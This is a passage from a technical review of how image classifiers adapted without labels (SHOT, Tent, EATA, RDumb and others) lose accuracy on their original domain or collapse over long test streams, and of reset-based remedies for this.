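The first five classes, all motor vehicles or trains, account for 90 per cent of the total loss in source accuracy. The largest gains on the target were in other classes. For knives, accuracy on real images (the target) rose from 5 to 95 per cent, while accuracy on synthetic images (the source) fell by less than seven points. Accuracy on synthetic images fell by 61 points for motorcycles and 44 for trains, and neither class gained much on real images. Accuracy on cars fell on both.

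A plausible explanation is that vehicles look alike, so a change that helps the model recognise one class also makes it mislabel similar vehicles as that class. The source model recognised only 6.3 per cent of real trucks. SHOT rewards predictions that spread over all the classes, which pushes the model to answer "truck" more often, sometimes correctly and sometimes for images of cars. Yang and colleagues report the accuracy for each class but not which wrong answers the model chose, so this explanation remains a guess.

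Yang and colleagues also saw losses similar in size to SHOT's with a method of their own, which trains the model to give each target picture the same prediction as its nearest neighbours. Without the mask they added to protect source knowledge, accuracy fell by 27.5 points on VisDA's source images and 11.5 on Office-Home's.

### Six methods in one framework

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the networks, the source training and the number of passes differ. For the 2023 CoSDA paper, Feng and colleagues therefore re-implemented earlier source-free methods in a single framework, with the same type of network and twenty passes over the target data, and ran them on four benchmarks. The largest, DomainNet, has an official test set and 345 classes in six styles: photographs (the "real" domain), infographics, clip art, paintings, sketches and crude line drawings ("quickdraw").

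Besides SHOT, they tested SHOT++, which adds an auxiliary training task; NRC and AaD, which take pseudo-labels from a picture's nearest neighbours; and DaC and EdgeMix, which train the model to give consistent answers when a picture is altered. Their DomainNet results, averaged over all thirty pairs of source and target, are as follows.

| Method | Target accuracy gained (points) | Source accuracy lost (points) |
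|---|---|---|
| DaC | 7.4 | 21.8 |
| SHOT | 9.0 | 28.1 |
| SHOT++ | 9.8 | 28.6 |
| NRC | 10.9 | 29.4 |
| EdgeMix | 11.3 | 30.1 |
| AaD | 12.3 | 30.7 |

Across the two columns, methods that gained more accuracy on the target always lost more on the source, which is the trade-off Feng and colleagues describe. Every method lost between 2.5 and 3.1 times as much as it gained. The extra loss per point gained varies, though. AaD gained 3.3 points more than SHOT on the target and lost only 2.6 points more on the source.

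The trade-off between target gain and source loss is much weaker when the method stays the same and the target changes. Hard targets bring smaller gains than easy ones, with at least as much source loss. Averaged over the five possible sources, SHOT gained 15.5 points on photographs and lost 24.8 on the source. It gained only 2.1 points on infographics and lost 24.9 on the source, while on Quickdraw it gained 3.6 and lost 53.1.

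The extreme case is a model trained on photographs and adapted to quickdraw. SHOT raised its accuracy on the drawings from 4.54 to 7.08 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on photographs by 69.33 points, from 81.31 to about 12 per cent. All six methods lost between 56 and 73 points on photographs, and the best of them, AaD, gained 6.3 points on the drawings. The source model misclassifies 95 per cent of the drawings, so most of the initial pseudo-labels are wrong. SHOT replaces them with labels from class centres, but it computes those centres from the same poor predictions.

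A large loss in source accuracy sometimes comes with a large gain in target accuracy. When SHOT adapted a model from quickdraw drawings to photographs, accuracy fell by 55.9 points on the drawings and rose from 5.2 to 33.6 per cent on the photographs.

Feng and colleagues also adapted the photograph model to infographics, clip art, paintings, sketches and quickdraw, in that order. With SHOT, NRC or AaD, accuracy on photographs fell from 81.31 per cent to 10 per cent or less. Backward transfer was below −35 for all three, and about −31 for DaC. Much of this loss may come from the last step, since adapting directly from photographs to quickdraw left SHOT, NRC and AaD with 9 to 14 per cent accuracy on photographs. The forgetting also made it harder to learn new domains. NRC and AaD had the highest target accuracy when there was only one target, but in the sequence they did much worse on the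 later domains than the paper's own method, which is designed to forget less.

### Why the two sets of SHOT figures differ

Both papers report results for SHOT on VisDA and Office-Home.

| | Target accuracy after (%) | Source accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VisDA, Yang and colleagues | 82.2 | 23.9 |
| VisDA, Feng and colleagues | 84.6 | 15.5 |
| Office-Home, Yang and colleagues | 70.8 | 12.0 |
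| Office-Home, Feng and colleagues | 71.0 | 11.7 |

The studies differ in method most clearly in which source images they test on. VisDA and Office-Home have no official test split. Yang and colleagues made one, while Feng and colleagues followed the more common practice of training on all the source images and measuring forgetting on the same ones. Feng and colleagues describe this in an appendix and, because of it, base their main conclusions on DomainNet. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so testing on them should understate forgetting.

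That fits the direction of the gap on VisDA but probably not its size. Yang and colleagues' source model scored 99.6 per cent on synthetic images it had never seen, so before adaptation it could have scored only slightly higher on images it had seen. The class figures suggest another cause, that the two runs settled on different boundaries between similar classes. On the source, trucks lost 3.3 points in Feng and colleagues' run and 36.3 in Yang and colleagues', trains lost 19.8 and 43.9, and skateboards lost 20.2 and 7.3. The two adapted models also differ on real vehicles. One recognised 55 per cent of cars and 57 per cent of trucks, and the other 71 and 48. Yang and colleagues used the original SHOT code, while Feng and colleagues used their shared framework, with its own learning rates and number of passes. The runs could therefore have diverged for several reasons, and no experiment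 has tested which is right.

The pattern of losses is similar under both protocols. The same five vehicle classes account for 90 per cent of the loss in source accuracy in one paper and 85 per cent in the other. The results are closer on Office-Home, where domain pairs that include clip art, as source or target, lost an average of 15.4 points in Yang and colleagues' test and 15.1 in Feng and colleagues'. The remaining pairs lost 8.7 and 8.4 points respectively.

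Even so, the two 12-point losses on Office-Home measure different things. Yang and colleagues measured a fall from 83.9 per cent on unseen images. The 11.7-point loss that Feng and colleagues report is on images the model had already learned, and it probably began from a much higher accuracy, because networks typically score near 100 per cent on their own training images. A company that wants to know how its camera will do on next summer's pictures needs the loss on unseen images.

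In Feng and colleagues' tests on Office31, a smaller benchmark, adaptation reduced source accuracy very little when the domains were close. Two of the three domains are photographs from a webcam and from a digital SLR camera, and the third is product pictures from Amazon. SHOT lost 0.1 points of source accuracy going from the webcam to the SLR and 0.2 going the other way, compared with 6 to 8 points on the pairs that involve Amazon.

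### Online adaptation on ImageNet

Niu and colleagues ran the corresponding test for Tent, the basic online method. They used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and the harshest of the five severity levels in ImageNet-C. For each of the fifteen kinds of damage, the model processed 50,000 damaged images in batches of 64, or about 780 updates. They then measured its accuracy on the undamaged originals.

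One version of the experiment reset the model to its source weights before each new kind of damage. Clean accuracy after adaptation was still lower than the original model's throughout, and the drop grew with the severity of the damage. Each severity level has the same number of images, so extra updates cannot explain the larger drops.

The run that collapsed was the other version, in which Niu and colleagues never reset the model. Its accuracy fell to 0 per cent on both clean and damaged images, and the steep decline began after the third kind of damage, or about 2,300 updates. Adapting the model again on the clean images during the test did not restore its accuracy. Niu and colleagues' own method, which skips unreliable images and penalises changes to important weights, kept clean accuracy close to the original level in both versions.

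Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, found a far smaller drop in source accuracy with the same type of network and the same damaged images. They adapted only the scales and shifts, using either entropy minimisation or a form of pseudo-labelling whose loss function limits the influence of wrong labels. Before testing on clean ImageNet, they corrected the normalisation statistics to match the source domain.

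| Severity of the damage | Clean accuracy after pseudo-labelling (%) | Clean accuracy after entropy minimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| 1 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 68.0 |

Each entry is an average over the kinds of damage. At the lowest severity, adaptation did not reduce source accuracy. At the highest, entropy minimisation reduced it by 6.2 points and pseudo-labelling by 4.4. These losses varied widely between kinds of damage, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for entropy minimisation and 3.0 for pseudo-labelling.

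The restored statistics do not seem to explain the contrast between 68 per cent and zero. Tent takes its statistics from the current batch, as do several of its successors according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), so Niu and colleagues' model also used clean statistics on clean images.

The amount of adaptation is a more likely explanation. Rusak and colleagues adapted a fresh copy of the source model to each kind and severity of damage, after choosing the learning rate and number of passes on four other kinds of damage. They report that both of their methods collapse after too many passes. They stopped adapting before that point, while the model that Niu and colleagues did not reset carried every update into the next domain.

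### How much of the loss comes from the normalisation statistics

A change in the normalization statistics could cause source forgetting even if the weights stayed the same. Suppose one channel inside the network has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on summer pictures, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on winter ones. The source model passes on a summer value of 1 unchanged. After adaptation, the layer subtracts 1 and divides by 2, so the same value becomes 0, and every later layer receives an input it was not trained on. Restoring the summer mean and standard deviation fixes this completely, while undoing a change in the weights requires the old weights. If most source forgetting came from the statistics, the company could fix it by storing a few thousand extra numbers.

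Re-estimating the statistics can substantially improve accuracy on the target data. Rusak and colleagues measured mean corruption error, which is a model's error divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averaged over all kinds and severities of damage. Their unadapted ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Re-estimating the statistics alone lowered this to 62.2, and entropy minimisation on the scales and shifts lowered it to 51.6. The statistics thus accounted for 14.5 of the 25.1 points of improvement.

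Yang and colleagues made the only direct measurement of how much the batch normalisation statistics contribute to the loss of source accuracy. Restoring the statistics in their own model recovered a third of the loss on Office-Home and about a sixth on VisDA. During adaptation they trained only the batch normalisation layers, the last layer of the feature extractor and the classifier, and used a mask to limit changes to the last two. They locate the forgetting in the inner layers, where only normalisation parameters change. If the statistics account for so little of it, most of the damage there must come from the scales and shifts, the parameters that Tent trains.

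This agrees with Rusak and colleagues' table. They restored the statistics to isolate the effect of the scales and shifts, and clean accuracy still fell by four to six points at the highest severity. Their unadapted network scores 74.2 per cent in this test, about two points below the 76.1 per cent they list elsewhere for a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet, probably because they estimated the statistics from batches of images instead of using the stored values. A company that re-estimates its summer statistics is therefore unlikely to get back quite the model it started with.

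It is unknown whether the same proportions hold for SHOT. SHOT trains the entire encoder, so its weights can drift further, and it lost 23.9 points on VisDA, compared with 9.2 for Yang and colleagues' protected model. Restoring the statistics recovered 1.6 points for their model, which would be a small share of SHOT's loss, but SHOT's statistics may have moved by a different amount. Finding out would require adapting SHOT, restoring its original statistics and testing it again.

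### Recent tests with weak source models

More recent papers still run this kind of test, though sometimes on models that have little accuracy to lose. In *SCoDA*, Agrawal and Mukherjee (2025) start from a source model that learned its features without labels. When they adapted such a model from DomainNet's infographics to its clip art, accuracy on clip art rose from 21.15 to 37.68 per cent, while accuracy on infographics fell from 16.85 to 16.74 per cent. They call the loss negligible and describe the result as near-perfect preservation of source knowledge.

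That is hard to judge because Agrawal and Mukherjee's model started with such low accuracy. It was wrong on five infographics out of six, so it could not lose much, and the ones it got right were presumably the easiest. On the same pair, in Feng and colleagues' tests, a source model trained with labels lost 14.8 points under SHOT, almost as much as Agrawal and Mukherjee's model had in total. On Office-Home, Agrawal and Mukherjee's own charts show that the adapted model made more mistakes on the source domain than it had before adaptation.

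They got a very different result with DINO, another way of learning features without labels. After adaptation from art to clip art on Office-Home, accuracy on art fell from 48 per cent to 4, and accuracy on clip art fell from 15.19 to 0.29. Random guessing among 65 classes would score about 1.5 per cent, so the model collapsed on both domains rather than forgetting art while learning clip art. These figures need some caution, because another table in the paper shows the DINO model improving on clip art, from 48.00 to 51.32 per cent.

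The recent paper *Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, summarizes forgetting in one score and does not give source accuracy before and after adaptation. It lists the score for SHOT, Tent and other methods on PACS, a benchmark with four visual styles, and takes the baseline numbers from an earlier paper. SHOT's score, where higher means less forgetting, ranged from 58.3 to 86.5 over ten arrangements of the four styles, so a single run can be very misleading. The arrangements differ in the source domain as well as in the order of the targets.

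### What the tests leave unexplained

A before-and-after test measures how much source accuracy changed. Finding the cause requires comparing runs, and the runs in these papers differ in several ways at once. Feng and colleagues' results for SHOT runs that start from the model trained on photographs show this difficulty.

| Target | Target accuracy at the start (%) | Target accuracy gained (points) | Accuracy on photographs lost (points) |
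|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 45.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Infographics | 17.4 | 0.9 | 18.1 |
| Clip art | 45.6 | 9.2 | 21.7 |
| Sketches | 32.4 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| Quickdraw | 4.5 | 2.5 | 69.3 |

The source model's initial accuracy on a target domain does not consistently predict how much it forgets. It starts at the same accuracy on paintings and clip art, yet adapting to clip art reduced source accuracy nearly three times as much. It starts far lower on infographics than on clip art, but adapting to infographics reduced source accuracy less. Only the Quickdraw result suggests that forgetting is worst where the model starts with the most wrong answers, as the theory of pseudo-labels would predict.

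Distance between the domains could explain some of the differences, since line drawings share little with photographs beyond their outlines. The number of updates could too, since DomainNet has several times as many quickdraw images as clip art images, and twenty passes over a larger set mean more steps away from the source weights. In Niu and colleagues' two experiments, the model without resets received more updates than the one with resets, but it also went through many kinds of damage instead of one, so either difference could have caused the collapse.

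Separating these causes requires runs that change one thing at a time. Adapting to equal numbers of images from each target would hold the number of updates fixed. Adapting with the true target labels would show how much a model forgets without labelling mistakes, and the difference from the usual run would show how much forgetting wrong pseudo-labels cause. None of the tests above includes such a run.

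A single test at the end also cannot show when the model lost accuracy. Niu and colleagues tested the model after each type of corruption and found that clean accuracy began to fall steeply after the third. If they had tested only after the fifteenth, they would have recorded the same final accuracy of zero without knowing whether the model had failed early or late.

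## Long-stream tests: model collapse and periodic resets

A model can adapt well through most of a test and then fail almost at once. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports an example in which a vision transformer went through the fifteen kinds of image corruption in ImageNet-C in turn, training on its own pseudo-labels. It beat the unadapted model on each of the first nine, with an average accuracy of 54.2 per cent against 41.1. On the tenth, fog, its accuracy fell to 6.2 per cent, and on the last five it never exceeded 1.5. A test that ended after nine kinds would have shown a gain of 13 points and missed the collapse.

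The usual long test for ImageNet models joins the fifteen kinds of damage, at the highest severity, into one sequence of 750,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is too short, and that two other features make slow failure hard to see. First, difficulty varies widely along the sequence. The unadapted transformer above scored 73.6 per cent on brightened images and 8.6 per cent on low-contrast ones, so a fall in accuracy may mean only that the images became harder. Second, the damage switches abruptly, whereas real fog thins out over hours.

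### The Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark

Press and colleagues built a longer test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each image has up to two types of damage. The severity of each runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To measure how hard each mixture is, they applied it to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. With 210 ordered pairs of damage types and 441 severity combinations, this took 463 million images.

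They then chose a target accuracy, say 17 per cent, and moved from one kind of damage to the next while keeping accuracy close to that target. A run might start with fog alone. Each step lowers the fog by 0.25 or raises the snow by 0.25, following the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target. When the fog reaches zero, the next kind of damage starts to replace the snow. Because the unadapted model's accuracy stays roughly level, a lasting decline in an adapting model's accuracy comes from its own updates.

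The benchmark has an easy, a medium and a hard split, on which the unadapted ResNet-50 scores about 34, 17 and 2 per cent. Each split has nine runs, one for each combination of three orderings of the damage and three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step). A run contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. On the medium split, a full transition from one kind of damage to the next takes 34 steps on average, or about 68,000 images at the middle speed.

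All these images come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times per run, with a different crop, flip or mixture of damage. The benchmark tests whether a model stays stable over many updates, but it has much less variety than 7.5 million pictures taken on a real road.

### Most methods end below the unadapted model

The table gives average accuracy over whole runs and includes the older 750,000-image sequence for comparison. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of its own weights and resets a few randomly chosen weights to their source values at each step. EATA, from Niu and colleagues, skips unreliable images and adds a Fisher regulariser. ETA is EATA without the regulariser. RDumb, Press and colleagues' baseline, trains with ETA's loss and resets all weights to their source values every 1,000 updates.

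| Accuracy (%) | Older sequence | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the medium split, Tent, CoTTA, ETA and three other methods that Press and colleagues tested all collapsed in the looser sense of scoring below the unadapted model. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics for each batch, which involves no training and carries nothing over between batches, beat all six.

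These results depend on more than stream length. ETA averaged 1.1 per cent over the medium runs. If it had matched the unadapted model's 17.3 per cent for just the first tenth of those runs, its average would have been at least 1.7 per cent. ETA therefore did worse than the unadapted model over the first 750,000 images, although it scored 43.8 per cent on the older sequence of the same length. Constant difficulty may bring on failure sooner, perhaps because it removes the easy stretches that steady the model in the older sequence. The number of classes also seems to matter, since Tent did not collapse even after 100 million images on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes.

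The ranking of individual methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran the benchmark in a common code base. ETA scored 19.0 per cent on the medium split, compared with 1.1 in Press and colleagues' results, and EATA scored 0.8 on the hard split, compared with 8.7. RDumb's scores hardly changed, at 39.4 against 38.9 on medium and 9.8 against 9.6 on hard. RDumb resets every 1,000 updates, so small differences between implementations have little time to grow.

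EATA also failed when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-50. It beat the unadapted model on the older sequence, with 44.4 per cent accuracy against 40.1, but on CCC medium it scored 38.5 per cent against the unadapted model's 42.0, while RDumb reached 50.2. Press and colleagues tried strengthening EATA's regulariser, but accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent when the penalty was 1.5 times as strong and to 16.5 per cent when it was twice as strong.

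Resets do not always help either. On the hard split, Swin, a different transformer, scored 9.3 per cent without adaptation and 8.0 per cent with RDumb.

### What low scores on damaged images say about the source domain

CCC contains only shifted images, so it does not measure source accuracy, but its lowest scores suggest that source accuracy has fallen too. The unadapted model scores 17.3 per cent on the medium split using only what it learned from ordinary photographs. A model that scores 1.4 per cent on the same images has lost most of that ability and is unlikely to still recognise clean photographs well. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent without resets, it could no longer recognise clean photographs well.

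CoTTA's 7.7 per cent is weaker evidence of lost source accuracy, because a model can get worse at recognising objects through noise and still recognise them in clear pictures. High scores are almost no guide to source accuracy. EATA's 35.4 per cent is twice the unadapted model's score, but EATA may still have lost accuracy on clean images, since Rusak and colleagues' models lost four to six points on them while improving on damaged ones.

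### Why entropy minimisation first helps and later harms

Entropy minimisation can improve accuracy even when all of the model's initial predictions on the adaptation data are wrong, although training on wrong predictions might be expected to reinforce them. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this on ImageNet images with moderate noise. They removed every image that the source model classified correctly, 45 per cent of the set, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten best guesses, the gain was still 7.9 points.

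Their explanation is that entropy minimisation groups similar images more tightly in the features that the network computes before its last layer. Suppose the features of snowy stop signs are scattered across the regions that the classifier labels "stop" and "yield". If the updates draw them together near the features of clear stop signs, the classifier will label most of the snowy signs correctly, including some it got wrong before. A mislabelled picture can therefore contribute a useful update. This effect doesn't appear in the earlier yield-sign example because that example models only one picture.

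To test the explanation, Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 updates on each of many sets of damaged images. They sorted the features of images from sixteen broad classes into sixteen groups and tracked two quantities. The silhouette score is high when groups are tight and well separated. The shift distance, as they call it, is the average distance between the centre of each group and the average features of the matching class in undamaged ImageNet images.

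Accuracy rose at first and fell later. The groups of features became tighter in both phases, in more than 98 per cent of cases. In the first phase they stayed near the features of undamaged images, and the sets whose groups tightened most tended to gain the most accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the second they drifted away, and the sets whose groups drifted furthest tended to lose the most (correlation −0.79). Tent does not train the last layer, so the classifier's boundaries stay fixed. If a tight group of stop signs drifts across a boundary, the classifier mislabels the whole group.

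These are correlations across datasets, and the experiment did not hold the drift fixed to test whether accuracy would survive. The drift is consistent with what happens to source accuracy, because clean images pass through the same altered layers.

The road camera's owner could not measure this drift directly, because the shift distance requires features of source images. Press and colleagues suggest counting how many of 1,000 images change their predicted class during adaptation, giving more weight to predictions that were confident at first. Across 23 datasets, this method estimated the unadapted model's accuracy to within 5.75 percentage points on average. The owner could use it to judge how badly the summer model copes with snow, but not to predict when the second phase will begin.

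In 2023, Press and colleagues reproduced both outcomes, stable accuracy and collapse, in a model with only a normalisation layer and a linear classifier. The data were two clouds of points, one for each class, with noise added mostly at right angles to the direction separating them. With noise of variance 4, entropy minimisation found weights with high accuracy and stayed there. With variance 25, it reached the same region but then left it, because relying on the noise gave more confident predictions. The scale parameters kept growing after the collapse. They also grew in a ResNet-50 on the medium split, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had fallen. The size of the weights is therefore a poor warning sign, and a penalty on large weights may act too late.

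### The case against a fixed interval

Resets work because accuracy rises quickly at the start of adaptation. On four kinds of corruption set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates, then declined more slowly than it had risen. With a reset every 1,000 updates, accuracy therefore needs only a short time to rise again after each one. Press and colleagues tried several reset intervals on the same data.

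| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Within this range, resetting too often hurts performance more than waiting too long. But in the Entropy Enigma runs, the length of the first phase depended on the data, so an interval that suits one stream may not suit another.

Lim and colleagues measured the short-term effect of RDumb's resets on the hard split by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before and after each one. About 40 per cent of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier level. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. Across all resets, accuracy fell by an average of about two points in the short run. Resets still helped overall, since ETA scored 0.3 per cent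 on this split without them and 9.8 per cent with them.

Resetting on a fixed schedule works less well when changes come at irregular intervals. Lim and colleagues randomised the length of the benchmark's stages and added fixed resets to ROID, a method that keeps mixing some of the source weights back into the model. On one hard run with regular stages, the resets raised accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent. With stages of random length, they lowered it from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent.

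Another approach is to stop the training objective from rewarding collapse. *ZeroSiam* adds a small trainable layer before the classifier, minimises the entropy of the answers that pass through it, and penalises any difference between those answers and the network's answers without the layer. On snowy images, Tent's scores grew rapidly, while ZeroSiam's levelled off. However, a model that never collapses can still lose source accuracy, and only a reset restores the exact weights that the supplier delivered.

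### Restoring the source weights when the domain changes

Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when the data change. They keep a frozen copy of the source model and run every batch through it to get the mean and variance of each channel in its last block of layers. A running average of these values describes the current domain.

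For each new batch, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the running values and the batch's own. The earlier channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on summer pictures, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on winter ones. An ordinary summer batch with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 has a divergence of 0.005, while the first winter batch has a divergence of ln 2 + (1 + 1)/8 − ½ = 0.44, nearly ninety times as large. The method averages the divergence over channels and layers, and restores the source weights when the result jumps more than fifteen standard deviations above its recent average.

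On a standard sequence of fifteen types of image corruption, resetting when the detector found a change worked almost as well as resetting at every true change. Tent's average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 31.6 per cent without resets, 68.7 with resets at every true change, and 68.4 with the detector. On ImageNet-C, it was 30.5, 40.1 and 39.9 per cent. When severity rose and fell one level at a time on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 73.2 per cent with the detector, compared with 71.9 for CoTTA and 65.1 for EATA.

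CCC changes in steps a quarter of that size, and a running average may follow such small steps without registering a jump. The detector also has nothing to detect during a long stretch of unchanging weather. In the Entropy Enigma runs, Tent reached the second phase on a single kind of damage, so a model could collapse during such a stretch and stay collapsed until the weather changed. Lim and colleagues also tested another scheme that resets when the data shift sharply away from the source. Adding it to ROID raised accuracy on the hard split from 11.8 to 15.5 per cent but lowered it on the medium split from 40.2 to 35.8 per cent.

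### Adaptive selective reset

Lim and colleagues' own method monitors the model's predictions instead of its inputs. It averages the raw class scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p, and computes a concentration score C = Σ p ln p, which rises towards 0 as the predictions concentrate on one class. SHOT's variety term uses the same formula, but its p is the average of the individual pictures' probabilities.

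The difference matters when a few predictions are very confident. Suppose there are two classes, "car" and "pedestrian", and a batch has two pictures, one with scores of 8 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. Averaging the scores gives 4 and 0.5, which makes "car" 97 per cent likely and C equal to −0.13. Averaging the probabilities makes "car" only 63 per cent likely and C equal to −0.66. Lim and colleagues want C to respond to confident predictions because these cause most of the harmful updates. When they averaged probabilities instead, accuracy on the hard split fell to 0.69 per cent.

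The method resets when C for the current batch exceeds a moving average of its past values. For a motorway camera that sees almost nothing but cars, this average is already high, so a batch full of cars need not trigger a reset. On the hard split, the correlation between C and the accuracy of an ETA model had a magnitude of 0.88.

The excess determines how much of the network to reset, starting from the output. For a ResNet-50, the proportion of layers reset is 0.5 + 20 × (C − average), up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 resets the last 70 per cent of layers, and an excess of 0.025 resets all of them. Lim and colleagues start at the output because earlier work on training with wrong labels found that damage begins there. In their tests with ROID on the hard split, resetting all the layers each time gave 16.0 per cent, always resetting the last half gave 20.8, and varying the proportion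 gave 21.4. Most of the gain came from sparing the earlier layers.

The third component is a recovery penalty, which draws the model back towards what it had learned before its resets:

λ Σ F̄ᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)², summed over the trainable weights θᵢ.

Here θ̄ᵢ is a long-run average of the adapted values of weight i, and F̄ᵢ is an average of its squared gradients, which is large for weights that strongly affect the loss. This regulariser pulls weights towards values learned on earlier target domains, rather than towards the source model as the ordinary Fisher regulariser does. Its strength λ equals 5φ², where φ is the share of the batch on which the adapted and source models disagree, so λ is 1.25 at φ = 0.5 and about 4 at φ = 0.9.

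Added to ROID, the full method reached 22.2 per cent accuracy on the hard split, against 15.4 for ROID with fixed resets. The reported 44 per cent gain is relative. The absolute gain is 6.8 points, and the model still misclassifies nearly four images in five. The gains over fixed resets were 1.7 points on the easy split and 2.8 on the medium one. With a vision transformer, the hard-split gain was 2.4 points, or 9 per cent in relative terms. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on part of one hard run, which may favour that split. Most of the improvement comes from the method's resets, since a version with only the resets reached 19.4 per cent, while ROID alone scored 11.8. Each batch takes 0.20 seconds instead of 0.125.

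### When clear pictures return

Suppose the road camera has been adapting to snow for weeks and the weather clears. If it classifies one picture per second and resets every 1,000 batches of 64, it returns to its source weights about every 18 hours. Until the next reset, it classifies clear pictures with weights that have had up to 1,000 updates on snow. Niu and colleagues reset their model before each kind of damage, about every 780 updates, and those runs are a fair guide to the effect. Clean accuracy fell, but the model did not collapse. Over a week-long thaw the loss would be small, but a single clear afternoon could easily fall between two resets.

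When a batch of clear pictures suddenly arrives, the change detector can pick up its difference from the running winter statistics and restore the source weights before the model classifies that batch. Niloy and colleagues tested source accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images after each of the fifteen kinds of damage. Tent's accuracy fell steadily, CoTTA and EATA lost less, and the method with the detector stayed almost level with the source model. But each kind of damage had only 10,000 images, so the model had made about eighty updates since its last reset, provided the detector had caught the change. The test is therefore weak evidence about clean accuracy after months of snow without a reset. A few clear pictures in a mostly snowy batch would probably not trigger a reset, and the winter-adapted model would classify them.

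Adaptive selective reset cannot detect the source domain. Clear pictures of varied objects should not make the predictions more concentrated, so they would not trigger a reset. If something else triggers one, the layers near the input may keep the values they learned in winter. The recovery penalty could make this worse. The source model is usually right on clear pictures, so frequent disagreement with it suggests that the adapted model is wrong, but the penalty then pulls harder towards the weights learned in winter. ROID would offset some of this by mixing source weights back in.

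Lim and colleagues scored the method only on shifted images, so the size of its effect on source accuracy is unknown. In their tests, the method did retain what it learned on target domains. Over twenty rounds of the same four kinds of image damage, its accuracy rose from 35.7 to 43.0 per cent, while the model with fixed resets ended where it began, at about 35.7 per cent. This retention would help the camera in its second winter but would not protect its accuracy in summer.

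## Experiments that change the order of the adaptation data

The same pictures could reach the road camera's model in different orders. The model may adapt to autumn before winter or the reverse. Fog, snow and rain may fill separate weeks or arrive in one afternoon, and a motorway camera may record only cars for an hour. In the two-weight linear model, one order of two target domains left the source error at zero and the other raised it to 0.25. The effect of order is harder to isolate in a real network, because changing the order often also changes which domain is the source and which domains count towards the score.

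### The order of domains

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran eight methods on ten random domain orders for each of three benchmarks: five sets of digit images, the four styles of PACS, and a ten-class subset of DomainNet. The model trains on the first domain with labels, then adapts to the others in turn without labels. Every method keeps 200 images in total from the domains seen so far, including the source, so none of these runs is strictly source-free.

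They test the model on every domain after each stage. The forgetting score for a domain is the model's average accuracy on it at all later stages, so higher is better. The overall score averages these scores over the source and every target except the last, which has no later stage.

On the digits, the overall score of SHOT+ (SHOT++ without its final training stage) ranged from 25.1 to 77.0 over the ten orders. Only part of this range is an effect of order, because the orders start from different sources and the score leaves out the final domain, which also varies. For example, two of the orders begin with MNIST and then MNIST-M, a coloured version of it. Tent scored 50.8 in the one that ends with the postal digits of USPS and 61.4 in the one that ends with a set of synthetic digits. In the first order, its accuracy was 35.3 per cent on the synthetic digits and 85.1 per cent on the postal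 digits, which were left out of the score. Counting the postal digits instead of the synthetic ones would raise the four-domain average by about 12 points, which is more than the 10.6-point gap between the two orders.

A fair comparison needs two orders with the same first and last domains. The overall tables contain one such pair for the digits and one for PACS.

| Forgetting score (higher is better) | SHOT+ | Tent | EATA | RaTP |
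|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits → house numbers → USPS → MNIST-M → MNIST | 62.2 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Synthetic digits → USPS → MNIST-M → house numbers → MNIST | 57.2 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| Art → cartoon → photo → sketch | 73.0 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| Art → photo → cartoon → sketch | 81.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 87.5 |

Changing the order of the adaptation data shifted SHOT+'s results by 5 to 9 points, and those of Tent, EATA and RaTP (Liu and colleagues' own method) by at most 1.5. SHOT+ probably moves further from the earlier weights than Tent and EATA do, because it trains for thirty passes on each domain and they make only one. But RaTP also trains for thirty passes, and its results hardly varied, so the number of passes cannot be the only cause.

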